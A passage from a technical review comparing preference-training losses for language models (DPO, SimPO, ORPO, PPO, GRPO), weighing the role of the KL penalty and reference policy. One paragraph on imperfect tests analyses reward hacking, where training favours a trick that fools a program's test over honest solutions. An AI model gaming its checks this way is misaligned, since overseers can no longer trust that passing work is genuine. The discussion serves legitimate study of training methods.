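| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

The Arena-Hard figures are uncertain by about plus or minus 2 points, so the results don't clearly separate the four pairwise losses, two of which use a reference policy. The paper's summary says that after tuning, all methods "perform similarly or worse than DPO", although SimPO and ORPO did best on Arena-Hard. DPO and identity preference optimization did better when the starting model had been trained on only 1 to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

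The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is clearer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, dividing the eight methods into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference of all 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. The pattern was mixed on the smaller model, and nearly every loss did well on summaries.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together. The DPO derivation recovers rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which is a reason to avoid this. In the three-response example, the exact optimum gives B an implicit reward of 0.23 and C an implicit reward of 1.23. If annotators chose C over B, a pointwise loss would keep pushing B down even though the gap between them is already right. With equal tuning, the reference policy therefore showed little benefit, but the results did support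 the cancellation of Z(x).

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five runs each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. ORPO came closest, with 53.9 per cent against DPO's 49.8, but missed the strict threshold needed when testing 19 rivals. Because ORPO still led by four points, this result is weak evidence that the loss makes no difference.

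SimPO, at 38.2 per cent, was the only variant significantly different from DPO. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5. At Li's settings, meeting the margin requires each chosen token to be, on average, 148 times as likely as each rejected one, compared with 1.2 times at β = 2.5 with the same γ. Yet with a 7-billion-parameter model SimPO was the best method, at 85.8 per cent against DPO's 83.9, so the ranking evidently depends on the model as well as the settings.

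### The same removal with fresh samples

SimPO never samples from the policy during training, so its success doesn't show whether reinforcement learning needs the reference policy. To test this, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either the KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus, with the same reward model and training algorithm.

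At the learning rate that suited the KL runs, every model trained with the entropy bonus quickly over-optimized. Lowering the rate tenfold stabilized the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at a rate 20 times lower, while its KL run remained stable at the original rate.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond differently when the policy drifts from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 100 million draws, and training has raised this to once in 100. The KL penalty deducts 13.8β from the response's reward, while an entropy bonus without length normalisation still adds 4.6β. The bonus shrinks as the response becomes more common, but it never pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

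Tightening PPO's clipping range, which limits each update, did not help either. Çağatan and Akgün set it to 0.01 per cent on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which still drifted further with each update and eventually over-optimized. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be partly noise, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at every bonus strength they tried, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

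### DPO against PPO and other online training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Xu et al. and Tajwar et al. as evidence that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks, given careful tuning and fresh samples. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across varied datasets and found that PPO did better even with the same models and initial training data. But PPO also scores new responses throughout training, so the result doesn't show whether its advantage came from its loss or from the extra data. The paper also found that the quality of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the responses.

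Li's comparison has the same problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0 per cent of GSM8K problems after training with a version of GRPO, 54.4 per cent after plain imitation of correct solutions, and 49.1 per cent after DPO. DPO's pairs came from the model itself, so unfamiliar data can't explain why it did worse. But the GRPO runs drew new responses as the policy changed, used a different loss and had no KL penalty, and any of these could have helped.

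Fresh samples alone were not enough, since two other online algorithms in the same study, GSPO and CISPO, reached 39.6 and 5.2 per cent after one pass through the data. Li attributes about 9 points to online training and about 1 point to the choice of loss. The 1-point estimate is too low given Li's own results, in which identity preference optimization beat DPO by 3.2 points at that size. The 9-point estimate mixes the effect of fresh data with that of the loss.

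A cleaner test keeps the loss and changes only the data. The SimPO experiments come close, because only the Instruct settings used the model's own responses. DPO gained 9.7 and 14.3 points over the starting model in the Instruct settings, and 6.7 and 12.0 in the Base settings. The starting models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

PPO also uses its fresh samples both to collect new scores and to estimate the KL divergence, so a comparison with DPO varies both at once. Estimating the KL divergence can't replace collecting new scores because, as Chen and colleagues note, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the preference comparisons cover the policy's current outputs.

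### Rewards that a program can check

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the usual recipe for training on checkable rewards in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues report that most such systems, including DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, keep a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was zero in Li's runs.

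When rewards are 1 or 0, the KL penalty can matter more for the variety of correct solutions than for the success rate. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. The nearest policy that always solves it makes every correct solution 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046 points of reward, against a gain of 0.99, so it hardly affects the success rate. But all correct solutions earn the same reward, so without the penalty, a policy that always gives one of them scores as well as a policy that keeps their original variety.

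Imperfect tests make this more serious. Suppose the reference policy produces an honest solution once in 1,000 draws and a trick that fools the test once in 100,000. With a KL penalty of any strength, the exact optimum keeps that ratio, so about 1 per cent of passing responses are tricks. Without a penalty, the ratio can take any value. But if the problem is so hard that honest solutions appear only once in a million draws, the trick accounts for 91 per cent of passing responses even with the penalty.

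When a developer drops the KL term, clipping is often the only explicit limit left on how far the policy can move. It limits change relative to the policy that produced the current batch, not the policy at the start of training, so changes can accumulate. With a clipping range of 20 per cent, 50 updates in the same direction could make a token about 9,000 times as likely. Wu and colleagues mention another safeguard, mixing a small share of supervised updates into the reinforcement learning.

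Li's GRPO run did no visible damage to the model's other abilities. The model averaged 59.5 per cent on three general benchmarks, against 59.3 before the run. But this result comes from one small model after three passes through the data, and Li tested GSM8K using only the model's most probable answer, which can't reveal a loss of variety.

Preference training still has a role because most chatbot requests have no program to check the answer. In 2026, Chen and colleagues described direct preference methods as widely used because they need little computation and memory.

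### How much credit the derivation deserves

One explanation of this record is that preference methods succeed because of good comparisons, careful tuning and simple code, and that the mathematical justification is added afterwards. SimPO fits this explanation well. Meng and colleagues designed it to address a mismatch between training and generation, and others later derived it from maximum entropy. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) also derives SimPO, along with several other variants, from a single framework by choosing different priors. A framework that fits so many existing methods doesn't explain why one works better than another. The maximum entropy derivation did suggest something new, that the same objective might work online, but in the experiments it mostly didn't.

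Results also depend heavily on tuning and implementation. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the chi-squared results of Huang and colleagues, and that the DPO implementation they used did not beat its starting model on a public dialogue dataset.

The other explanation is that the derivation led researchers to this family of losses, and that developers replaced the terms they removed, sometimes unintentionally. The ablation of length normalisation and the unstable online runs support this. But researchers also found similar losses, such as SLiC-HF and RRHF, without the derivation. Liu and colleagues describe RRHF as already comparing average log probabilities without a reference policy and adding an imitation term.

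SimPO roughly puts RRHF's score into DPO's logistic loss. Even without its margin, SimPO reached 16.8 and 30.9 per cent on the two Mistral models, compared with 11.6 and 25.3 for RRHF. The logistic loss may therefore add about 5 points, unless RRHF's imitation term lowered its results. That loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO's derivation combines with the exact solution of the objective. For training on recorded pairs, there is better evidence for the logistic, pairwise form than for the reference policy. The reference policy still looks hard to replace when a policy trains online against a learned reward model.
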